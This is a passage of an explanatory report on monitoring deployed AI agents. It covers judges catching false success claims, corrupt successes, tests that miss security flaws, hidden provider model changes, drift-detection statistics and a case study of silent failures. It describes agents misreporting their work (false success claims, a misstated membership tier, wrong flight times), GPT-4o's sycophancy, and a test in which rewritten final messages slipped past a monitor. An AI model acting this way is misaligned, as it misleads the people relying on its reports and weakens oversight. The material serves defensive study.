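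Advani reports that on τ²-bench, a team reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier ranks most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false successes. Reviewing 5% would catch 51% of them, and 72% of the flagged runs would be false successes. The best judge caught only 13% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs.

The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier, compared with about 45% of those used to test the judge. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's figures to a 7% share raises its recall to roughly 16%, so most of the classifier's advantage in recall remains.

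However, the 72% is probably too high for new tasks, because the published combinations of recall and precision imply an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.83 on tasks absent from training. If false successes made up 2% of runs instead of 7%, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 22% of alarms would be real.

In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident report of success, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. All 50 runs were now false successes, and the classifier flagged only 10 of them. Advani counts those 10 as cases where the rewriting misled the classifier, but the bigger problem is the 40 it missed. An agent trained to sound right could produce many such runs.

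### Newer judges

All five of Advani's judges were fairly old by late 2026, and newer ones do better on some tests. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges based on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus reached an AUROC of about 0.92 to 0.93 on recorded agent runs. That score covers failed runs in general, many of which are easier to recognize than a false claim. The judges' F1 scores were 84% to 90% for detecting agents stuck in a loop, but only 27% to 34% for unwanted side effects.

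*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test that resembles the kettle refund. People recorded themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, such as designing two similar logos. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. In one case, the instructions called for a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, coloring it neatly and exporting it.

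The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but also 28.2% of the correct ones. Both rates were worse when it received the whole recording at once, without tools. These items were chosen to be hard, because three other models had often misjudged them. On easier items, GPT-5.5's average accuracy across the two kinds of recording was 92.6%, compared with 80.9% on the hard ones. If 2% of a business's runs failed and the judge performed as it did on the hard items, only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

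Tools did not help every model. Qwen 3.6 27B's average fell from 77.6% to 70.4% when it had to search the recording itself.

### A judge's errors change with the agent

Operators also use judges to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If a judge accepts a share a of correct runs and a share f of failed runs, and the agent's true success rate is p, the judge reports a success rate of

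q = ap + f(1 − p).

If the judge's acceptance rates for correct runs (a) and failed runs (f) stay the same, the judged difference between two versions has the right sign but is too small. But suppose both versions succeed 70% of the time, the judge accepts 90% of correct runs from each, and the new version's failures look more convincing, so f rises from 20% to 40%. The judged success rate then rises from 69% to 75%, although the actual success rate hasn't changed.

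Li had three judges assess code changes by 35 coding agents on 250 real software issues, and used tests to check the judges' verdicts. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed changes when they came from more capable agents, even on the same task. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent showed the same association. This is a particular problem for silent failures, because a more capable agent would fail less often but the judge would miss a larger share of its failures.

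Correcting for the judge's error rates, as measured on the old version, raised the error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because those rates no longer applied. Li recommends checking a sample of current runs from both versions against a reliable reference.

### Giving the monitor better evidence

An LLM judge that reads a run has to infer the final state from what the agent saw and said, while a program can read the state directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 recorded runs of agents using desktop software. The program agreed with the humans on 113 runs and the LLM judge on 95, although both used the same checklist. Some results looked roughly right on the screen but were wrong in the application's data. Dip and colleagues' judge likewise became useful only once it had the results of extra queries.

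Agents can use such evidence before they make a claim. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed three-dimensional objects in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Agents working in a single attempt claimed to be done in 153 of 156 cases, and in 22 of these the object was valid but failed at least one requirement. Agents that could measure the object before claiming success produced 5 such failures. They claimed success less often, but the number of correct objects they delivered with a claim of success rose from 98 to about 121.

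Smyth and colleagues graded their file reviews by using code to establish which files the agent had opened and a language model only to identify what the agent claimed in its report. The same division could be useful for the shop's refunds. A language model would pick out messages that announce a payment, and ordinary code would look for a matching entry in the ledger.

### Right final state, wrong conduct

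Comparing the final state with the reference misses failures that leave the database as it should be. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call these corrupt successes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A GPT-5 judge then checked whether the agent

- followed the company's policy,
- described that policy correctly,
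- did what it said it did,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

A success that broke any of these requirements counted as corrupt, so the category includes false statements as well as skipped steps. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 38% to 56% of Kimi's and 76% to 78% of Mistral's, depending on the domain. GPT-5 solved 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation.

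In one run, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague and wrote in the transfer note that she was a Gold member. The run got full marks on the benchmark because the agent had looked up the profile and changed nothing in the database. The colleague might have granted compensation the airline did not owe. In another run, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m.

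Cao and colleagues read all 131 successes that the judge had flagged as corrupt in the airline domain and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This precision is high, but nobody measured how many corrupt successes the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and may have been more lenient with them.

The GPT-5 judge's results may differ from those of Advani's judges for several reasons. It was newer than most of them, and it answered narrower questions. Many of those questions, such as whether the agent's note matches the profile it retrieved, depend on information inside the run. Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task was complete. The two studies don't show which difference mattered most.

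The same reading uncovered mistakes in the benchmark. One customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules did not allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new flight. She accepted, but her message also contained the marker that ends the simulation, so the agent could not book it. The agent received full marks only because the run ended there. A booking would have changed the database and scored zero, and an agent that truthfully reported the booking would have looked like a false success. Any errors in the final state that the benchmark counts as correct therefore carry over into the measured rate of false success.

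### Code that passes its tests

A coding agent's work is usually checked against a set of tests, which can only reveal problems that somebody thought to test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, by Bai and colleagues, examines code that parses and passes the available functional checks but leaves a security flaw in place or adds one. In one example, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which can let an attacker run commands of their own. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

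The researchers ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security tasks. A scanner and a set of scoring rules flagged 252 results that had passed the functional checks. Manual review confirmed 170, including 39 partial fixes that still left a plausible way in. In 82 of the 170, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 36 it added one that was too weak, and in 52 it created a new flaw, often in a configuration file nobody had asked it to write.

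All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular flaws. The count of 170 in 1,030 runs is therefore not a failure rate, even for security work. The count also excludes flaws that the scanner and scoring rules missed.

Several of the frameworks had a second agent review the code, and in the confirmed cases it rarely noticed the flaw. These cases don't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because Bai and colleagues studied only flaws that survived to the final version. The 170 cases therefore exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the first agent fixed. The reviewers did let serious flaws through, including some of the 22 that the researchers rated critical across all frameworks. In one case, the reviewer approved code after checking that it worked, without checking whether a user could make it read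 files outside the permitted folder.

A security scan after the tests would catch some of these flaws if it covered every file the agent produced, not just the one the agent was asked to repair. Someone would still have to review the alarms, since 82 of the 252 in this study were false.

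## Audits and incident reports: when the model itself gets worse

The shop's agent refunded the clearance jacket because its model had got worse, while the tools and the policy stayed the same. A model's provider might not announce such a change, or even know about it. The operator can detect it by giving the agent the same work again and comparing the results.

### What can change behind a name

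The model name in an API request refers to a service that the provider can change. Some names point to the newest version. Others are pinned to one version, often by a date, which suggests that the model will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) write in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to verify that it does.

An update can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A provider can also store the same weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the smaller version needs fewer expensive chips. The rounding slightly changes the model's output.

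The provider may also route some requests to another model, for example when the requested one is overloaded. A bug in the software that runs the model can make its answers worse even if the weights haven't changed. Finally, someone can change a setting, such as the default reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before answering) or the system prompt (instructions given before every conversation).

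These changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. From August 5, one of them sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs and gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more, because the system tended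 to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

The other two bugs affected how the servers chose each token, the short piece of text that a model writes in one step. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other was a compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. This fault depended on details such as how many requests a server handled together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

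Anthropic's usual benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Bugs like these are also hard to detect when they affect only a small share of tasks. Suppose a misrouted task succeeds 60% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of tasks are misrouted, overall success falls by only 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take about 250,000 test tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, overall success falls by 4.8 points and about 740 tasks each time would be enough, but only if they were run during the worst hour. Tests on a separate development server might miss a routing error entirely. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

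Users noticed sooner, but their reports were hard to interpret. Complaints began in early August and at first looked like ordinary variation. They jumped on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Specific examples from users eventually helped the engineers separate the bugs and led them to reverse the token-selection change for another model, Opus 3. They first deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished rolling it out in mid-September.

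Even after a fault is fixed, operators can use the dates and model names in public reports like this one and *Model output quality* (2025), from Anthropic's incident log, to choose which past tasks to recheck.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes in the company's products.

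| What the company changed | Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted |
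| Added length limits to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected the API. An operator who tested the model only through the API would have found nothing wrong, even if its own staff were getting worse work from Claude Code. Operators need to test the whole agent, with the same harness and settings they use for real work.

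The clearing bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and employees' use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A test suite that starts every task in a new session would never trigger it, so at least one test for a support agent should include a customer who replies after a long break.

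The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the 3% drop only later, when they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

By then, users were complaining loudly. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some customers had canceled their subscriptions. Such complaints are good evidence that something changed, but they can't show how much, because each of the three changes affected different users at different times and people who had no trouble had little reason to post.

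### An update that users liked

User feedback can also mislead. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's standard evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began restoring the previous version on April 28.

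One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks it may have weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. The same ratings would be a poor way to monitor for sycophancy, because people often approve of agreeable answers.

A support agent whose model becomes more agreeable may similarly accept a customer's argument that the clearance rule shouldn't apply to him. The shop's satisfaction scores would then rise along with its wrong refunds. OpenAI's report doesn't measure how the update affected this kind of work, but an operator can test for this weakness with tickets in which a persistent customer asks for something the policy forbids.

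### Better and worse at once

A single score can be a misleading measure of an update. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The fall had a narrower cause than a loss of mathematical ability. In March, GPT-4 usually followed the instruction to reason step by step, but in June it skipped the steps and answered "No" to almost every question. Half of the test numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%. On a test made up mostly of composite numbers, the June version would have scored very well.

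The programming results were similarly split. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% passed, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but a harness that expected bare code would have stopped working. In another test, GPT-4 ran inside an agent that searched Wikipedia, and its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least some of the March failures, the model had found the answer but written it in a format that the harness couldn't read.

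The study compared two separately dated versions, so it shows the effect of an update rather than a hidden change to a pinned model. It also shows why an operator should test the complete agent on its own tasks before switching versions.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can't detect a hidden change just by sending the same prompt twice, because the answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences can change an answer, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran 100 prompts through commercial services and through their own copies of the same two models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

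A two-sample test instead asks whether two collections of answers differ more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the service under test. For an openly available model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it can be the service's own earlier answers.
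2. Measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Find the average similarity within the reference answers (A), within the service's answers (B), and between the two collections (C). The distance between the collections is A + B − 2C.
4. Mix all the answers for each prompt, divide them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

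Suppose two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 22, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both collections came from the same source, all three averages would be similar and the distance would be close to zero. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles produced a distance of 12 or more, the p-value would be about 1%.

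In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

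### A different answer may be just as good

None of this proves that the 11 services did worse work. A support agent might write "Your refund is on its way" one month and "We have refunded your card" the next. With enough samples, a two-sample test would detect the change in wording, even though the customer receives the same refund.

On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, explaining about 39% of the variation. Some pairs had similarly low accuracy but were far apart because one service gave incorrect code while the other produced nonsense.

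The test can also miss a change that matters. Its general-purpose prompts included requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, which would show little about whether a model still detects the word "clearance" in a long refund policy. An operator can run the test on its own prompts but still needs ground truth to decide which set of answers is better.

### Providers that might hide a substitution

Some audits have to account for a provider that wants to pass them. Cai and colleagues tested several methods against a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's writing style distinguished original models from quantized ones with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance. When only 20% of answers came from a quantized model, a two-sample test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

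Standard benchmarks often didn't reveal the substitution either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.8% when quantized, so the substitution would also make little difference to an operator whose work resembles the test. But quantizing the smaller Llama-3-8B lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark from 20.4% to 15.2%, so operators shouldn't assume quantization is harmless for every model and task.

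A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Private test tasks that look like ordinary customer requests are harder to recognize.

A stronger protection is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. In one test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The provider has to agree to use it, and it proves only that the server is running the declared software, which may still have bugs.

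Operators that buy access through a relay, a company that resells other providers' models, must also trust the relay. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares a relay's answers with fingerprints of the claimed model and tries to estimate the share of requests the relay diverts to another model.

### Cheap alarms for any change

Continuous monitoring has to be cheap, so Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability measures how likely the model was to produce a token, so it can reveal a small shift even if the reply stays the same. The values vary between identical requests, so the method compares averages over repeated requests, using the same shuffling procedure as a two-sample test.

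This method reached an AUROC of 0.92 on deliberately altered versions of five small models, compared with 0.88 for a small algebra benchmark and 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test. Checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for the benchmark. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025.

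Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They detected 36 likely changes at six of the providers, which together ran 147 of the services, or about one change for every four services. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the count doesn't measure how many of these services got worse.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to choose either of two tokens, so a slight change in the model can visibly change the reply. It costs about one-thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

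For an operator, an alarm from either method is a good reason to run a more expensive test of the agent's work.

### How many test tasks are enough

To measure whether work has got worse, an operator needs tasks with known answers. The shop could keep a set of support tickets with their correct outcomes, including one for a clearance jacket that should get no refund, and run them regularly on a test copy of its systems. The data in that copy should stay fixed so that a broken tool doesn't look like a worse model. Ordinary code should compare the final state with the right answer wherever possible, because an LLM judge can also change, which can shift the scores even when the agent hasn't changed.

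Suppose the agent normally succeeds on 90% of tasks (p₁), and the shop wants to detect a fall to 85% (p₂). It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The result is about 680 tasks before the suspected fall and 680 after it, and detecting a smaller fall takes many more.

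| Change in success rate | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | about 15,000 |
| 98% to 96% | about 1,100 |

The last row matters for agents that rarely fail. A fall in success rate from 98% to 96% doubles the number of failures, but a suite of 100 tasks would usually miss it.

### Using the same tasks twice

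The formula treats the two periods as unrelated samples. If the shop runs the same tasks in both periods, it can compare the results task by task and often needs fewer tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. Let b be the number of tasks that succeeded before and fail now, and c the number that failed before and succeed now. If the model's accuracy hasn't changed, each change is equally likely to go in either direction.

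For example, suppose 31 of 310 tasks flip, 23 for the worse and 8 for the better. A fair coin would land heads at least 23 times in 31 tosses only about 0.5% of the time, so the model has probably got worse. If the shop ignored the pairing and compared the overall success rates, it would calculate a probability of about 3%. When 10% of tasks flip, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point fall from 680 to 310, with the same error rates as before. The saving shrinks as more tasks flip, and disappears if the agent's results in one run are effectively unrelated to its results in the other.

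Kübler and colleagues used the test on a Llama model with parts of its computation quantized. Its accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks, but flips that lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.002% of the time. They report that the method can identify drops as small as 0.3%. A company with a few hundred tickets can't expect that sensitivity. If 10% of tasks flip, even a one-sided test would need almost 70,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3% drop.

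They also recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, because these add cost without helping the comparison. On one large benchmark, this cut the number of questions by almost half while keeping most of the flips. But a ticket that the agent has always handled correctly may still expose a new kind of failure, so the shop should keep the important ones, such as the clearance jacket.

### A running test

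Comparing whole periods can delay detection. If the model gets worse halfway through a week, the earlier good days partly hide the decline in that week's result. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a method from industrial quality control, instead updates a score after every task.

The score used to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.405, because failures are more likely at the lower rate. Each success adds ln(0.85/0.90), or about −0.057. The score can't go below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, such as 5.

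At a 90% success rate, the score tends to fall by 0.011 per task and stays near zero most of the time. At 85%, it tends to rise by 0.0122 per task, so it would take roughly 400 tasks after the drop in success rate to reach the alarm threshold of 5. The average is closer to 340 because a run of successes can't push the score below zero.

A lower threshold detects the fall sooner but raises more false alarms. These are approximate averages.

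| Threshold | Tasks from the fall to the alarm | Tasks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 260 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 340 | 15,000 |
| 6 | 420 | 42,000 |

At 100 test tasks a day, a threshold of 5 would detect the fall in three or four days and raise a false alarm about every five months. If the model got worse once a year, only about three in ten alarms would be real, for the same reason that monitors of rare failures have low precision. The shop should therefore run a larger test after an alarm before it changes models.

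The baseline has to be accurate as well. If the shop assumes a normal success rate of 90% but the agent's true rate is 88%, a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 1,500 tasks instead of every 15,000. Estimating the baseline to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 tasks, so the shop may need several weeks of results before it can trust the alarm.

### When tasks are not independent

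The whole-period and CUSUM calculations both assume that tasks are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely once the success rate is known. Real tests can easily break this assumption. Ten tickets run 68 times each give 680 results but cover only ten situations. If the test database goes down for ten minutes, every task in that time may fail, and ten failures in a row would add about 4 to the CUSUM score.

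Anthropic's routing bug would have caused the same problem, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. One test session might have gone entirely to good servers and another mostly to bad ones. If tasks run in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the shop would need about 1,300 tasks instead of 680. Running each task in a separate session, at different times of day, reduces this problem, but the shop still needs a few long or interrupted sessions to catch faults that appear only in those conditions.

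## Observation of deployed agents: how long failures stay silent and who notices

Experiments and benchmarks end when the task ends, so they can't show how long a failure would have lasted in a business or who would have noticed it. Only records of deployed agents can show this, and few operators publish them. The most detailed record comes from Wu, who followed his own AI assistant for eight weeks in 2026 and documented 22 silent failures. Shorter accounts from other operators suggest which of his findings might hold elsewhere.

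### One assistant, 22 incidents

The assistant runs on a single Mac and exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, have language models analyze it, and send the owner the results. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and 827 other automated checks.

An incident qualified for the study if it affected the live system, stayed hidden for a time while every automated indicator was green, and ended with a full postmortem, a written analysis of its causes. Wu built the system with Claude, Anthropic's model, which also helped write the postmortems and drafted the paper under his supervision. Wu and Claude classified the incidents, and no independent reader repeated the classification. Outsiders can check the dates and counts against public records, but the stated causes are Wu and Claude's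 own judgment. Wu doesn't claim that the same failures are equally common elsewhere.

### Five ways an error stays hidden

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

| Class | What happens | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | Correct code runs on a system that behaves differently from the one used for testing | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
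| B. Wrong assumptions | The code relies on a file location or input format that the live system doesn't provide | 4 | A model left out one line of its answer, so the owner received a separator where the title should have been |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | A component discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | For two days, an alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was an exhausted free quota |
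| D. Fabrication | The system turns an error into plausible content | 4 | A digest reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened |
| E. Missed steps and blind diagnostics | Someone forgets part of a deployment, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty result looks normal | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu considers only class D specific to systems that generate language. The scheme has no obvious class for the kettle refund, in which every tool works but the agent misunderstands the request. The study is therefore more informative about faults around a model than about the model's own mistakes.

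### How a malformed character became a platform crisis

The fabricated crisis began in a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. The job first uses a model to extract findings from the notes, then makes another model call to combine the findings into a report.

1. Some text scraped from the web contained a malformed character. The code that was writing a request to the model failed partway through, which left the request incomplete.
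2. The software that forwards requests to the models replied with an HTTP 400 error, the code for a bad request.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to standard output. The job used the same channel to collect the model's findings.
4. The job therefore stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" in its cache as if it were a finding.
5. The second model call received these error messages, along with an instruction to find themes. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
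6. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

The digest was unrelated to the real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison reports that the attack became public on July 16, 2026, which was after Wu's study had ended.

The false report broke no permission rules. The job needs to read notes, call models and message its owner, so any rule that blocked the false report would have blocked the genuine ones too. Wu's repair had several parts, but the decisive one was a small change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

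In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the model never fabricated an answer when its tool returned an error status. The second model call in Wu's system received no error status, because the error text arrived labeled as findings.

Wu documents three more fabrications. A system alert stayed in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. An evening digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in an internal changelog. When a model call failed during a weekly review, an ordinary script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. No model produced that text, so checking only what models write would miss this kind of fabrication.

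### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier (the design flaw that spreads it), and a concealer that keeps people from noticing it. In the Hugging Face case, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the shared output channel. The concealer was probably the lack of any check that the cache held findings rather than error messages.

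The same analysis applies to the shop's incomplete list. The trigger is whatever made the database drop two of the five items. The amplifier is a refund process that treats every list as complete, and the 200 status conceals the missing items.

Separating the causes helps an engineer choose a fix. Removing this malformed character achieves little, because the web will always contain others. Keeping logs apart from data protects the job from any error message a log might contain.

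Wu records a repair that was too narrow. The operators fixed a script that used a piece of code without loading it first. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. Another safeguard ignored the resulting errors and skipped the new validation in all eight. Every test still passed.

By the end of the study, Wu had turned 14 such lessons into programs that scan all the code for a known mistake. No mistake covered by a scanner had recurred, and all those that did recur had only been repaired locally. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the scanners had been running for a few weeks at most.

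### How long the silences lasted

Wu reports that failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. If a shop wrongly refunded one $140 clearance jacket a day, it would lose about $140 if nobody noticed for 13 hours and $8,400 if nobody noticed for 60 days.

In the 13-hour incident, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserves that file for instructions, and any text in it makes the model reply with a fixed acknowledgment when nothing needs attention. Another component removes the acknowledgment from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the owner's messages got no visible reply, although every component worked as designed.

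A permission rule solves this problem. When the agent tries to write to a reserved file, the harness now intercepts the attempt and substitutes a harmless placeholder. But nobody wrote the rule until the incident showed that the file was dangerous.

In the 60-day incident, a backup to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. Wu rejected six other explanations before finding this one. The search was harder because macOS had also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A restriction can therefore help cause a silent failure if software reports "nothing found" instead of "access denied". Wu's diagnostic tools now record a denial as a separate result.

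Wu concludes that how long a failure stays silent depends on how far the fault is from anything that monitors it, not on how complex the code is. The cases fit this conclusion, but it remains an interpretation because the study covers only 22 incidents and does not measure distance. The study also includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so the longest silences may be missing.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports at least one failure that went unnoticed for about five months. The operators discovered it on September 28, so it must have started around late April, during the eight weeks of the first study. Two jobs were using options that the program for saving notes didn't support. The program replaced each note's content with the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and reported success. It did this 327 times, and these notes went into the weekly reviews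 and nightly reports. Wu found the failure only because an unrelated question led to a count that came out as zero when it should have been positive. Reading each note back and comparing it with the submitted text would have exposed the failure at the first note.

### Who noticed

People noticed about 70% of the failures in the first study by reading the assistant's output and finding something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis from the day before. Wu describes this figure as qualitative and says it may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Unit tests caught almost none of the failures, but that is largely because of how the study selected them, since a failure that a test caught would not have become a silent incident.

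Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) describes a second system, in which a two-person Japanese calligraphy business uses about a dozen specialized agents. AI workers searched about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 and extracted about 1,900 failures that a person or some part of the system had caught. Between 57% and 63% of these needed a person to catch them, a share similar to the first system's. The labels are rough, since the evidence the AI workers quoted fully supported only 44% of them.

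In about 91% of failures, the agent already had the relevant rule or fact in its context. A missing rule explained at most 2.8% of the failures. Takase concludes that writing more instructions would address only a small part of the problem.

The evidence against written instructions is weaker than it first seemed. In 19 cases where agents redid work that the business had already settled, the human caught 14, automated checks caught five, and written instructions caught none. Takase later noted in a correction that this method could only have given written instructions a score of zero, because an instruction that works prevents the failure and leaves nothing to count, while an automated check leaves a log entry when it blocks something.

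Both businesses had a person who knew what good output looked like and could order a repair. The shop's customers are in a weaker position because each sees only one refund. An employee who regularly checks a sample of finished tickets against the refund policy would be closer to Wu's attentive reader. Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week to look at the system's output and does no coding during that time.

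### Checks that could not fail

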